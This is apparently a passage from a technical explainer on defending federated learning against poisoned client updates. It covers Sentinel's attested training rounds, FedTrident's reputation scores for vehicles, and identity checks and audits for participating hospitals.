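Ordinary attestation checks the device and the app, but an attacker might still interfere with training while the app is running. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes Sentinel, which also checks the training process. A protected part of the processor records which steps the program takes and how it handles important values, such as gradients. It then signs a report valid only for that training round, and the server rejects the update if the report shows tampering.

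In tests with 100 clients, backdoor attacks succeeded between 8% and 71% of the time under plain averaging and never with Sentinel. Training with Sentinel took 9% to 20% longer on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. All the attacks tampered with the training program or its values while it ran, which Sentinel is designed to detect. It does not fully protect against attackers with physical access to the device. It also cannot verify that the original data were true, so a user who deliberately gave the app false examples could still poison the model.

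### What a record adds after admission

Most of the trust scores above need an honest majority, and a gate makes one more likely by preventing one adversary from opening most of the accounts. It also gives the server a longer record of each client. If ten hospitals take part in every round, the server has 400 updates from each after 400 rounds. That is enough for the small constant shift described earlier to stand out, provided the honest hospitals have similar data. The insiders in the hospital study inverted all their outcomes, so those tests do not show how well the gate and the median would handle a subtler attack.

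Reputation can also prevent the server from banning clients too quickly. *FedTrident* (2026), a defence for vehicles that jointly learn to classify road conditions, raises a vehicle's score after a good update and lowers it after a bad one. It bans the vehicle only when the score reaches a minimum, so an honest vehicle can recover from a few false alarms. In the earlier example, where 1% of honest updates were wrongly flagged, waiting for four flags would reduce the share of honest clients banned within 50 rounds from 39% to about 0.2%. An attacker flagged in 60% of rounds would reach four flags after about seven rounds on average.

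Verifying identities also reduces the need to distrust newcomers, because the identity check can catch banned clients that try to return. A hospital that joins late could therefore have normal influence from its first round. This is safe only if the issuer links the hospital's record to the institution rather than to its key. Otherwise, the hospital could erase a bad record by asking for a replacement key.

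Verified identities also help when a hospital's record shows unusual updates but not their cause. The operator can ask how staff log outcomes, request an audit or have someone check the computer that sends the updates.
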